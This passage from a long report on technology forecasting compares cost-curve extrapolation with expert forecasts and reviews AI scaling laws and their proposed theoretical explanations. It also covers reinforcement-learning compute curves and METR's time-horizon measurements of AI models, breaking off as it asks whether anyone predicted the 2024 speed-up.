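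The curves' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The curves' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. Meng and colleagues warn against generalising from these results because they had few technologies, all in one sector, and no forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

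Both the experts and the curves were too pessimistic about costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a structural change in the energy sector, driven by policies and market forces. If so, neither method predicted the downward break in costs, but the curves were still more accurate than the experts during it. The International Energy Agency's solar outlooks were also too pessimistic.

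This doesn't show that causal models failed, because an expert's estimate is not a causal model. An expert who says that a panel will cost 50 cents may have reasoned from silicon prices and factory sizes, or may have extended the price trend by eye. Nobody else can see which causes the expert considered or which they held constant. Hsieh and colleagues' battery forecast was also wrong, but they published their assumption about cobalt, so anyone could find the mistake.

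Experts may do better if researchers ask them about causes. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customising. They then used data on other technologies to convert the answers into rates of cost decline. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. But this check covered three technologies whose history was already known. Nobody seems to have tested explicit causal models on the scale of the hindcasts, because that would require building dozens of models without letting hindsight influence them.

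Policy research has started to use the curves. Way and colleagues (2022) applied such forecasts to the world's energy system under three scenarios and found that a rapid shift to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to burn fossil fuels, even before counting climate damage. The result depends on renewables continuing to get cheaper as production grows. The error bands allow for slowdowns about as severe as those in past data, so they would be too narrow if slowdowns were unusually rare in that data.

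### Checking old predictions

Other researchers have collected published predictions and checked whether they came true. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen at all. They concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are better for predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late.

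A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast for 2000 was correct if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of longer ones were, even though their windows were wider.

Carie Mullins, one of the paper's authors, wrote a report on this research for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the report also found that trend methods did best on timing, and it warned against forecasts with no date or measurable outcome. Because the report and the paper cover the same research, they should count as one piece of evidence.

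Mullins (2018) followed this with *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that covered at least 400 long-range forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser, who received the study there, still thought that such research teaches little. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* he points out that long-range forecasters rarely say how confident they are and that there is usually no baseline to show how hard the predictions were, so few studies can show what made a forecast accurate.

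Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, are much more optimistic. They extracted 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources, which were mostly published in the 1990s and included an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of the predictions. Kott and Perconti describe the overall accuracy as "quite high". Predictions about information technology were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects such as weapons.

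Their test was also much easier. A prediction was correct if a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a tested prototype, and the assessors could give partial credit. Predictions lost no credit if the technology arrived fifteen years early. But Kott and Perconti removed qualifications, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", which makes the predictions look bolder than they were and might have lowered the score.

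The table compares the results from Fye and colleagues with two older studies that Kott and Perconti review.

| Forecasts | Horizon | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 years | 38 to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | 14% |
| Mental health care, made in 1981 | 30 years | 72% (13 of 18) |
| Computers and communication, made in 1967 | 33 years | About 80% |
| Other technologies, made in 1967 | 33 years | Under 50% |

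A longer horizon can't explain a rise in accuracy from 14% to 80%, so most of the difference must come from the subjects and the scoring rules. Timing also helped the 1967 computing forecasts. They were for 2000, a few years before clock speeds stalled, so the trend had not yet broken for forecasters who expected computers to keep getting faster.

### How often long trends stop

AI Impacts' catalogue of stalled trends gives a rough idea of how often trends break. Its eleven series, which include land speed, bridge spans, tractor efficiency and the temperature at which superconductors work, contain 23 periods of progress lasting 20 years on average. Those periods total about 460 years and were interrupted by 18 plateaus, or one every 26 years. At that rate, a trend has about a 4% chance of stopping in any given year and a 32% chance of stopping within ten years. For a trend that has already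 lasted 20 years, the Lindy rule gives almost the same ten-year chance, 33%.

The plateaus lasted between 5 and 53 years, with an average of 21. Several were still going when the data ended, so the true average is probably longer. Progress must have resumed after roughly two thirds of the plateaus, because there are twelve more periods of progress than there are series. Bridge spans, for example, stopped growing in 1937 and started again 45 years later. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a trend will stop could still be wrong to predict that it has stopped for good.

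These rates are probably too high for most technologies. AI Impacts took its series from a 1981 book on patterns of innovation and from its own research on sudden jumps in progress, and identified plateaus by eye. Many of the series are world records, which stay flat when nobody tries to beat them. Some of the plateaus fall during the Second World War, when engineers had other priorities. In two of the 18 plateaus, both in the energy of particle accelerators, progress slowed but didn't quite stop.

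A database of costs can also show steady progress in a technology whose performance has stalled. The speed of airliners stopped rising around 1960, but manufacturers could still find ways to lower the cost per seat.

### Which technologies get into the data

The cost databases have the opposite bias. Researchers can include a technology only if somebody recorded its cost for years, which usually means people kept buying it. The many technologies that failed in the laboratory, or sold for three years and disappeared, leave no series to test. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine MIT Technology Review had a poor record at picking breakthrough technologies in advance.

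Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 13% a year. Excluding these was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they applied the test to each complete series, including the years their hindcasts were supposed to predict. A technology that improved for a decade and then got more expensive would therefore be more likely to be dropped. They report that their basic results hardly changed when they varied which data they included.

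In their table, 39 of the 53 remaining technologies are chemicals or metals, such as polyethylene, styrene and ammonia. Much of the chemical data comes from a Boston Consulting Group book published in 1972, so those series end before the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the price of the raw materials for plastics. A large part of the best-known test of technology forecasting therefore covers an industry's postwar boom but not the shock that might have broken its trends. Nagy and colleagues used nearly the same database.

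Larger samples do not necessarily remove selection bias. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, tested forecasts of how widely 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, would spread. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when the technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level. But all 120 were mature technologies, and the researchers kept only series that covered a complete S-curve. Nobody can know in advance whether a new technology will follow one.

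Statistical tests can find breaks in this kind of data after they happen. *From Sputnik to Starship*, for example, reports that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has fallen more per doubling of launched mass since about 2010 than it did before. None of the studies here scored methods on whether they predicted breaks, so they give no hit rate or false alarm ratio. They do support extrapolation as the default for forecasting the cost of a technology that people keep making, with a wide error band and a horizon of about ten years. More complicated formulas and unaided expert estimates have not done better than extrapolation on average.

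But a method can miss a break and still have a low average error. Suppose ten technologies are improving, and over the next ten years nine stay on trend and one stops improving. Extrapolation is 10% too high or low for the nine and wrong by a factor of three for the tenth. An engineer with a cruder model predicts the stop but is off by 30% on all ten. Averaging the logarithms of the errors gives a typical error of 22% for extrapolation and 30% for the engineer, so extrapolation scores better even though it missed the only break.

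## AI scaling laws and the theories that explain them, 2017 to 2026

To predict how an expensive training run will perform, companies that train large AI models depend on extending a curve fitted to much cheaper runs. Since 2020 researchers have also proposed causal models to explain why the curves have the shape they do, and these can be compared with the fitted curves.

### Three trends that people run together

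A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. Researchers measure how badly it predicts with a number they call the loss, or simply the error. When somebody says that AI progress is slowing, they could mean any of three trends:

- Error against compute, where compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This is the scaling law.
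- Compute against calendar time, which depends on how fast companies enlarge their biggest training runs.
- Capability against calendar time, such as the best exam score each year, or the length of task a model can complete.

In experiments, the part of a model's error that training can remove is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. With that exponent, this part of the error shrinks by about 19% a year if compute grows fourfold each year, but by only about 10% if money runs short and compute merely doubles. A plot of error over time would then show a break in the trend, even though the scaling law had not changed.

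Error could also stop falling with compute while capability keeps rising, if companies find a better way to train models after the text-prediction stage. Capability can also jump with no increase in compute, as it did in 2022. As with clock speed and transistor counts, a forecast of "a plateau in AI" can't be scored unless the forecaster says which quantity will plateau.

### What ten times more compute buys

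The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind paper:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the irreducible error, which even a perfect model would have because nobody can know for certain what word a writer will choose next. The term with N is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra error from limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6ND operations.

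The table applies the formula to Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained to test it, and to two hypothetical models with more compute, split equally between a larger model and more text.

| | Chinchilla | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Irreducible error | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
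| Model-size term | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.086 |
| Total error | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.81 |

The error is the average of −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the token that actually came next. An error of 1.94 is equivalent to guessing among 6.9 equally likely tokens. Ten times more compute reduces the equivalent number of tokens to 6.5, and the floor is 5.4. The total error falls by less than 4%, but the reducible part falls by 29%. Each further tenfold increase removes a similar share of the remaining reducible error.

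How much error is left to remove depends on E, the irreducible error. E is hard to estimate because, as with the ceiling of a logistic curve, the only evidence is how far the curve has already flattened. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) recovered data points from DeepMind's published charts and refitted the formula. It found an irreducible error of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. On this fit, Chinchilla had 0.16 of reducible error left, more than a third less than the 0.25 on the original fit.

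### A fitted law that changed in two years

Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported in 2017 that the error of several kinds of neural network fell as a power of the amount of training data. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported the same pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, and the researchers saw no sign of a bend.

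"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated how to divide a compute budget C between model size and data. It found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as only C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on just 1.9 times as much text. The largest models of the next two years were trained on little text for their size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and each trained on 300 billion tokens.

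Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow equally, so ten times more compute means about 3.2 times more of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. DeepMind's correction to the scaling law raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, from Gopher's 60.0% to Chinchilla's 67.6%. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

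The 2022 formula gives a rough estimate of the compute wasted by following the 2020 rule. At 10²¹ operations, about the scale of the largest runs behind the rule, the waste is about a fifth. At Gopher's budget, nearly 600 times larger, the rule gives a model of nearly 500 billion parameters and wastes more than four fifths. The rule's exponent was only slightly wrong, so the waste was small within the range of the data and grew large when the rule was extrapolated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives a general expression for the compute saved by correcting the rule.

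### What the experiments had left out

DeepMind's explanation involved the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each training step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's group had used the same long schedule for every run, so a model stopped early missed the lower rates later in the schedule, and training on less data looked less effective than it was.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation in an analysis of more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the OpenAI result, then removed the differences one at a time. The table shows how fast the best model size grew with compute, measured on two collections of web text. (The comparable OpenAI figure is 0.88, which Kaplan's group reduced to 0.73 with a correction for batch size.)

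| Set-up | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also counting the compute in the model's last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The learning-rate schedule that DeepMind had blamed made little difference, and the final set-up reached DeepMind's exponent without lowering the learning rate. DeepMind was right about how to divide the compute, but its explanation for the different earlier answer was mostly wrong.

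The causes that did matter all distorted the results for small models most. Leaving out the last layer undercounts the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, a period at the start when the learning rate rises from near zero, was so long that small models had to train on extra data to get past it. The batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between adjustments, was also too large for small models. These errors shifted the lower end of the line and changed its slope, so the line became less accurate the further it was extended. The errors were not visible in the fit. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the OpenAI method, the straight line still explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size.

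In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song trace part of the disagreement between OpenAI and DeepMind to what each group counted, including the apparently large gap between their exponents for error against compute (0.057 for OpenAI and 0.155 to 0.178 for DeepMind). OpenAI excluded the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, and the compute those parameters use, while DeepMind included both.

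DeepMind's 2022 result has held up, but it was less precise than stated. One of the three methods gave an exponent with an uncertainty range about 0.001 wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recalculated the exponent from the published chart and got a range more than forty times wider, centred on 0.50.

### A warning in the 2020 paper

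Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their laws could not all hold at every scale. They estimated that data should grow with training compute, C, as C^0.54 to avoid overfitting, where a model memorises its training text instead of learning general patterns. Their rule for efficient training increased data only as C^0.26. If both estimates held, the predicted error would eventually fall below the lowest error possible with that amount of data. They estimated that this would happen at about 10²⁴ operations and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and wrote that the laws must break down at or before that point.

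This forecast gave both the scale at which the trend would break and the cause. Gopher and Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³ operations, close to the crossing point, and at that scale DeepMind showed that the allocation rule was wrong because it called for too little data. The replacement rule, C^0.50, is close to the C^0.54 that the overfitting analysis had originally suggested.

Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that language models might reach their maximum performance at the crossing. That looks wrong, since companies have gone far past that point and their models have kept improving. As with lithography, the predicted limit depended on a design choice, which developers changed by training on more text.

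### Theories based on the shape of the data

None of this explains why error follows a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason as unclear. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which matter for forecasting because each implies that the law would stop holding under different conditions.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from geometry. A photograph with a million pixels is a list of a million numbers, but photographs of a turning face differ from one another in only a few independent ways. The number of independent ways is the dimension of the data, d. In their theory, a network divides the possible inputs into small regions and fits a simple function in each one. With N parameters it can handle about N regions, each of width

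s = N^(−1/d).

A straight-line fit across a region of width s is wrong by roughly s². The usual measures of error square that, so

reducible error ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

For d-dimensional data, halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters. When d is large, models therefore improve slowly as they grow, but they keep improving over a huge range of sizes.

The theory worked well on artificial data, where Sharma and Kaplan could set the dimension d themselves. It fit language poorly. The measured exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured at least 90 inside a GPT-type model. Strictly, the theory gives only a minimum exponent, so this mismatch doesn't refute it, but nobody could have used it to calculate the exponent for language in advance.

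According to the theory, scaling with model size stops when the model starts to overfit its data or when error reaches the floor set by the randomness of the text. The largest size at which the law still holds should grow exponentially with d. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this on artificial data with an error floor they had chosen, but they did not estimate that size for real language.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the geometric argument to cases where either data or model size is much scarcer than the other. Adding more of the scarce one reduces error slowly, with an exponent that depends on the data. Adding more of the plentiful one brings error towards a limit set by the scarce one, and the remaining gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data or the model's width. They found both patterns in image classifiers. Merging the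 image categories into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed them.

This predicts that the trend will bend into a plateau if a developer keeps enlarging a model on fixed data. The exponents can also be used to identify the binding constraint. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reported exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data in a chemistry model, which implied that data was the main bottleneck.

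### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. Common skills might include closing a bracket, and rare ones might include finishing a particular kind of proof. Models learn the most common first. Suppose the kth most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors whenever it needs one of the others, and adding up their frequencies gives

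reducible error ∝ n^(−α).

If each skill takes up a fixed share of the model, n is proportional to N and the error falls as N^(−α). For data, the model has to meet a skill some minimum number of times. The rarest skill it can learn from D tokens is then the one for which D · n^−(1+α) equals that minimum, so

reducible error ∝ D^(−α/(1+α)).

With DeepMind's exponent of 0.34 for model size, this predicts 0.25 for data. The original fit gave 0.28 and the refit 0.37.

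Michaud and colleagues confirmed the theory on toy problems. They then automatically sorted a real language model's behaviour into skills and found tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the power law the theory predicts. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts the exponent for model size but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

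It also explains how error can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly, because the error is an average over many skills learned at different times. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes evidence of this: sorting a model's errors by type of example reveals abrupt improvements that don't show in the average.

On this theory, the scaling law would bend if the frequencies of very rare skills stopped following the power law. But nobody can measure the frequency of skills that no model has yet learned, so the theory can't predict where that might happen. It is more useful for predicting the effect of repeated data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that training on the same text several times adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model should depend on the amount of unique text.

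### Overlapping representations

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, look for the cause of scaling laws in how a language model represents tokens. The model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. This width is at most a few thousand, but the model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, plus any more abstract concepts. The representations therefore have to overlap, which researchers call superposition, and the overlaps cause errors. When many representations are spread as evenly as possible across m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so the error should be proportional to 1/m.

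The overlap between representations could be adjusted in a small artificial model. With little overlap, the exponent depended on how often each feature occurred, as in the skills theory. With heavy overlap, the error was proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. Representations also overlapped heavily in four families of public language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and the fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04. DeepMind's models gave 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are slightly below 1.

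Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of scaling is reaching its limits, because widening models is inefficient. In DeepMind's models, parameters grew roughly as width to the power of 2.5, so halving this part of the error takes nearly six times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues expect depth, the number of layers, to become more important above 70 billion parameters, but they give no size or date at which the trend would break, so there is no prediction of a break to score.

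### Theories of 2026

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine that result with two others into one formula:

L = c₁ / τ^(1/3) + c₂ / m + c₃ / ℓ + L₀

Here τ measures how much training the model has had, m is its width, ℓ is its number of layers and L₀ is the irreducible error. The exponent of 1/3 is derived from how correction signals weaken as a model's predictions become more confident. The term with ℓ is based on the assumption that many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors.

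If developers keep the ratio of width to depth constant, both grow as the cube root of the number of parameters. The reducible error then falls as N^(−1/3) with model size, D^(−1/3) with data and C^(−1/6) with compute. Ten times as much compute would leave 68% of the reducible error, close to the 71% in DeepMind's fit. When Liu and Gore let the training exponent vary in four models from the public Pythia family, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence on width and depth is weaker, and they describe the whole theory as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

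In this theory, better designs and better data change the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ but not the exponents, so they would lower the curve without changing its slope. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) suggests instead that removing some of the training data, or presenting it in a better order, could change the exponents. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also warns that the exponents are not universal in the way physical laws are.

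The strictest test of any theory so far is in Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predicted the data exponent from the text itself, without fitting anything to the curve of error against data. Their argument has three steps:

- The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent links of size about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn to use only the links that are stronger than this, which reach back n* = P^(1/(2β)) tokens.
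- Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. With n tokens of context, the remaining avoidable uncertainty is proportional to n^(−γ).
- Putting n* into that expression gives reducible error ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of simple children's stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predict an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. They then trained models of two standard types, and the error fell at about the predicted rates.

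Cagnetta and colleagues also said the prediction should fail once n*, the length of the useful context, approaches the longest passage the model can take in, because extra data can then no longer extend the useful context. At β = 0.88, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much data. Their experiments reached only a few tens of tokens of useful context, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can take in passages of over 100,000. They don't know whether the theory applies at that scale.

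The table compares what the theories and fits imply for ten times more data.

| Source of the exponent | Data exponent | Share of the data term left after ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's original fit | 0.28 | 52% |
| Refit of DeepMind's data | 0.37 | 43% |
| Skills theory, from the model-size exponent | 0.25 | 56% |
| Liu and Gore | 0.33 | 46% |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, children's stories | 0.185 | 65% |
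| Cagnetta and colleagues, Wikipedia | 0.141 | 72% |

Some of this spread in the exponents comes from the different texts used. Liu and Gore propose that the low exponents describe an early phase of training and that their higher exponent applies later. If so, the curve would bend downwards and progress would speed up.

The theories also differ on what would happen if developers ran out of new text. Liu and Gore think training is limited by the number of steps, so a model could keep improving by training repeatedly on a sufficiently large and varied collection. In the skills theory, repetition cannot teach a model skills that were too rare in the text. This difference matters more for forecasting than the exact exponents, and experiments could resolve it.

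### Bends in the measured curves

Real scaling curves are less regular than the formulas. Kaplan and colleagues found a lump in their curve where two-layer networks overtook one-layer ones, and left the one-layer networks out of their fit. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the lowest error achievable at each level of compute curved slightly. Lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of the points had different slopes, which suggested that the best models at very large compute budgets might be even smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

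*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that many curves stay flat before they start to follow a power law, a shape the standard formulas can't reproduce. Caballero and colleagues had proposed a more flexible formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which joins several power laws with smooth breaks. It extrapolated quite accurately, usually with only a few breaks. With enough segments, however, such a formula can fit any smooth curve. It can also place a break only where the data already show one beginning, so it would not have helped the analyst of the printing press.

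Scaling laws are least reliable when used to predict useful abilities from error. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but that some of the model's abilities remained hard to predict. One reason is that steady improvement on each step of a task can look like a sudden jump in how often a model completes the whole task. If a task has 20 steps, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time, while a model that gets each one right 97% of the time completes it 54% of the time.

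Individual abilities also vary in ways that average error doesn't capture, so an accurate forecast of error isn't enough to predict them. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection, yet it did worse on 4 of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. Lourie, Hu and Cho reported in 2025 that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of the cases they reviewed.

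### Reinforcement learning and its sigmoids

After training models to predict text, companies now train them further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, often ones with checkable answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

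They used over 400,000 hours of processor time to find out how the results scale. Instead of a power law, they fitted a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of test problems the model solves, R₀ is that share at the start, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The equation is the logistic curve from the beginning of the report, with the logarithm of compute in place of time. If B is 1, a run with ten times C_mid gets 91% of the possible gain, and one with a hundred times C_mid gets 99%.

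Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 hours of a run and extending it to 100,000. The model's results followed it closely. A larger model's results also matched a curve fitted to 16,000 hours and extended to 45,000. These extrapolations, by a factor of two or three, are much smaller than the ten-thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4.

Progress can continue even when a sigmoid has a ceiling, for two reasons. First, the ceiling applies to one method of training. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing how the method scores attempts also moved it. Other changes mainly made the model reach the same ceiling sooner. The ceiling is therefore a design limit, like the lens apertures of 1977. Second, the share of problems solved cannot exceed 100%, so some flattening is unavoidable on a fixed test. A model that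 has levelled off on one set of problems may still improve a lot on harder ones.

It is also hard to tell when the ceiling is near. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the compute available to most researchers. A straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, fits the earlier part of the curve as well as the sigmoid does, and both explained over 99% of the variation on average. Extrapolations to as much as twice the compute were reliable in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

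### How this compares with chips in 2000

Agarwal and colleagues forecast clock speeds by splitting the trend into two factors, one of which had a known minimum of about eight gate delays per cycle.

AI researchers have a scaling formula that separates the effects of model size and data. In 2020 they used it to predict correctly, from the crossing of two fitted laws, that one way of using compute would fail. They have no limit equivalent to the eight gate delays. The irreducible error is a real limit, but estimates of it disagree, and error approaches it gradually rather than abruptly. The theories also disagree on the exponents. Only the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts an exponent for real language from independent measurements, and it has done so at small scale.

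Dennard scaling in 1974 is a closer comparison. Engineers had a rule that explained steady progress and knew of an exception to it, but could not say when the exception would matter. The comparison still makes the AI theories look somewhat stronger than they are, because Dennard's group derived its rule from well-established physics before the industry had built the smaller transistors, while most AI scaling theories came after the curves they explain.

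Chip designers also had the advantage of forecasting a quantity that customers could use directly. Even a perfect theory of how a model's error changes with compute would need a second theory to predict abilities from error. It also would not predict the supply of compute, just as the clock-speed forecast of 2000 left out power.

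## AI forecasts that can already be scored, 2024 to 2026

Nobody can yet work out what an AI model will be able to do from how well it predicts text, so forecasters usually start by plotting test results against release dates. They then either extend the line or argue that it is about to bend. Several of these forecasts can now be scored, including three that predicted a slowdown.

### How METR measures a time horizon

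The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself usually spends much less time on them.

METR uses 228 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's figure for those. Each AI model attempts every task six times.

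Write t for the human time and p for the model's chance of success. For each model, METR fits

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The parameter β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete an 8-hour task about 26% of the time. But success depends on more than length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

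### The speed-up of 2024

METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025 and applied it to models going back to 2019. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. METR noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six models to judge by. In early 2026 it recalculated with a larger task set. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, the new doubling time was about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone.

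| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

(The three figures for mid-2025, which tdo (2025) collected in *tdko's Shortform*, come from the older task set.)

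The last figure has a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

A change from seven-month to four-month doublings that lasts two years is an upward trend break. Other measures also point to faster growth. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined score from many tests, began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a separate set of machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months between 2023 and 2026. Its horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, three times METR's, so the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

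ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The possibility that METR's harder tasks went to stronger people remains untested. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

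The tasks may also explain part of the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take people 2 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and o3, when growth seemed to accelerate. But that range can't explain why the horizon has since grown tenfold in a year, from o3's 92 minutes to at least 16 hours.

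### Did anyone predict it?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that extrapolation assumes continuity. A forecast of the speed-up would therefore have had to come from a causal model.

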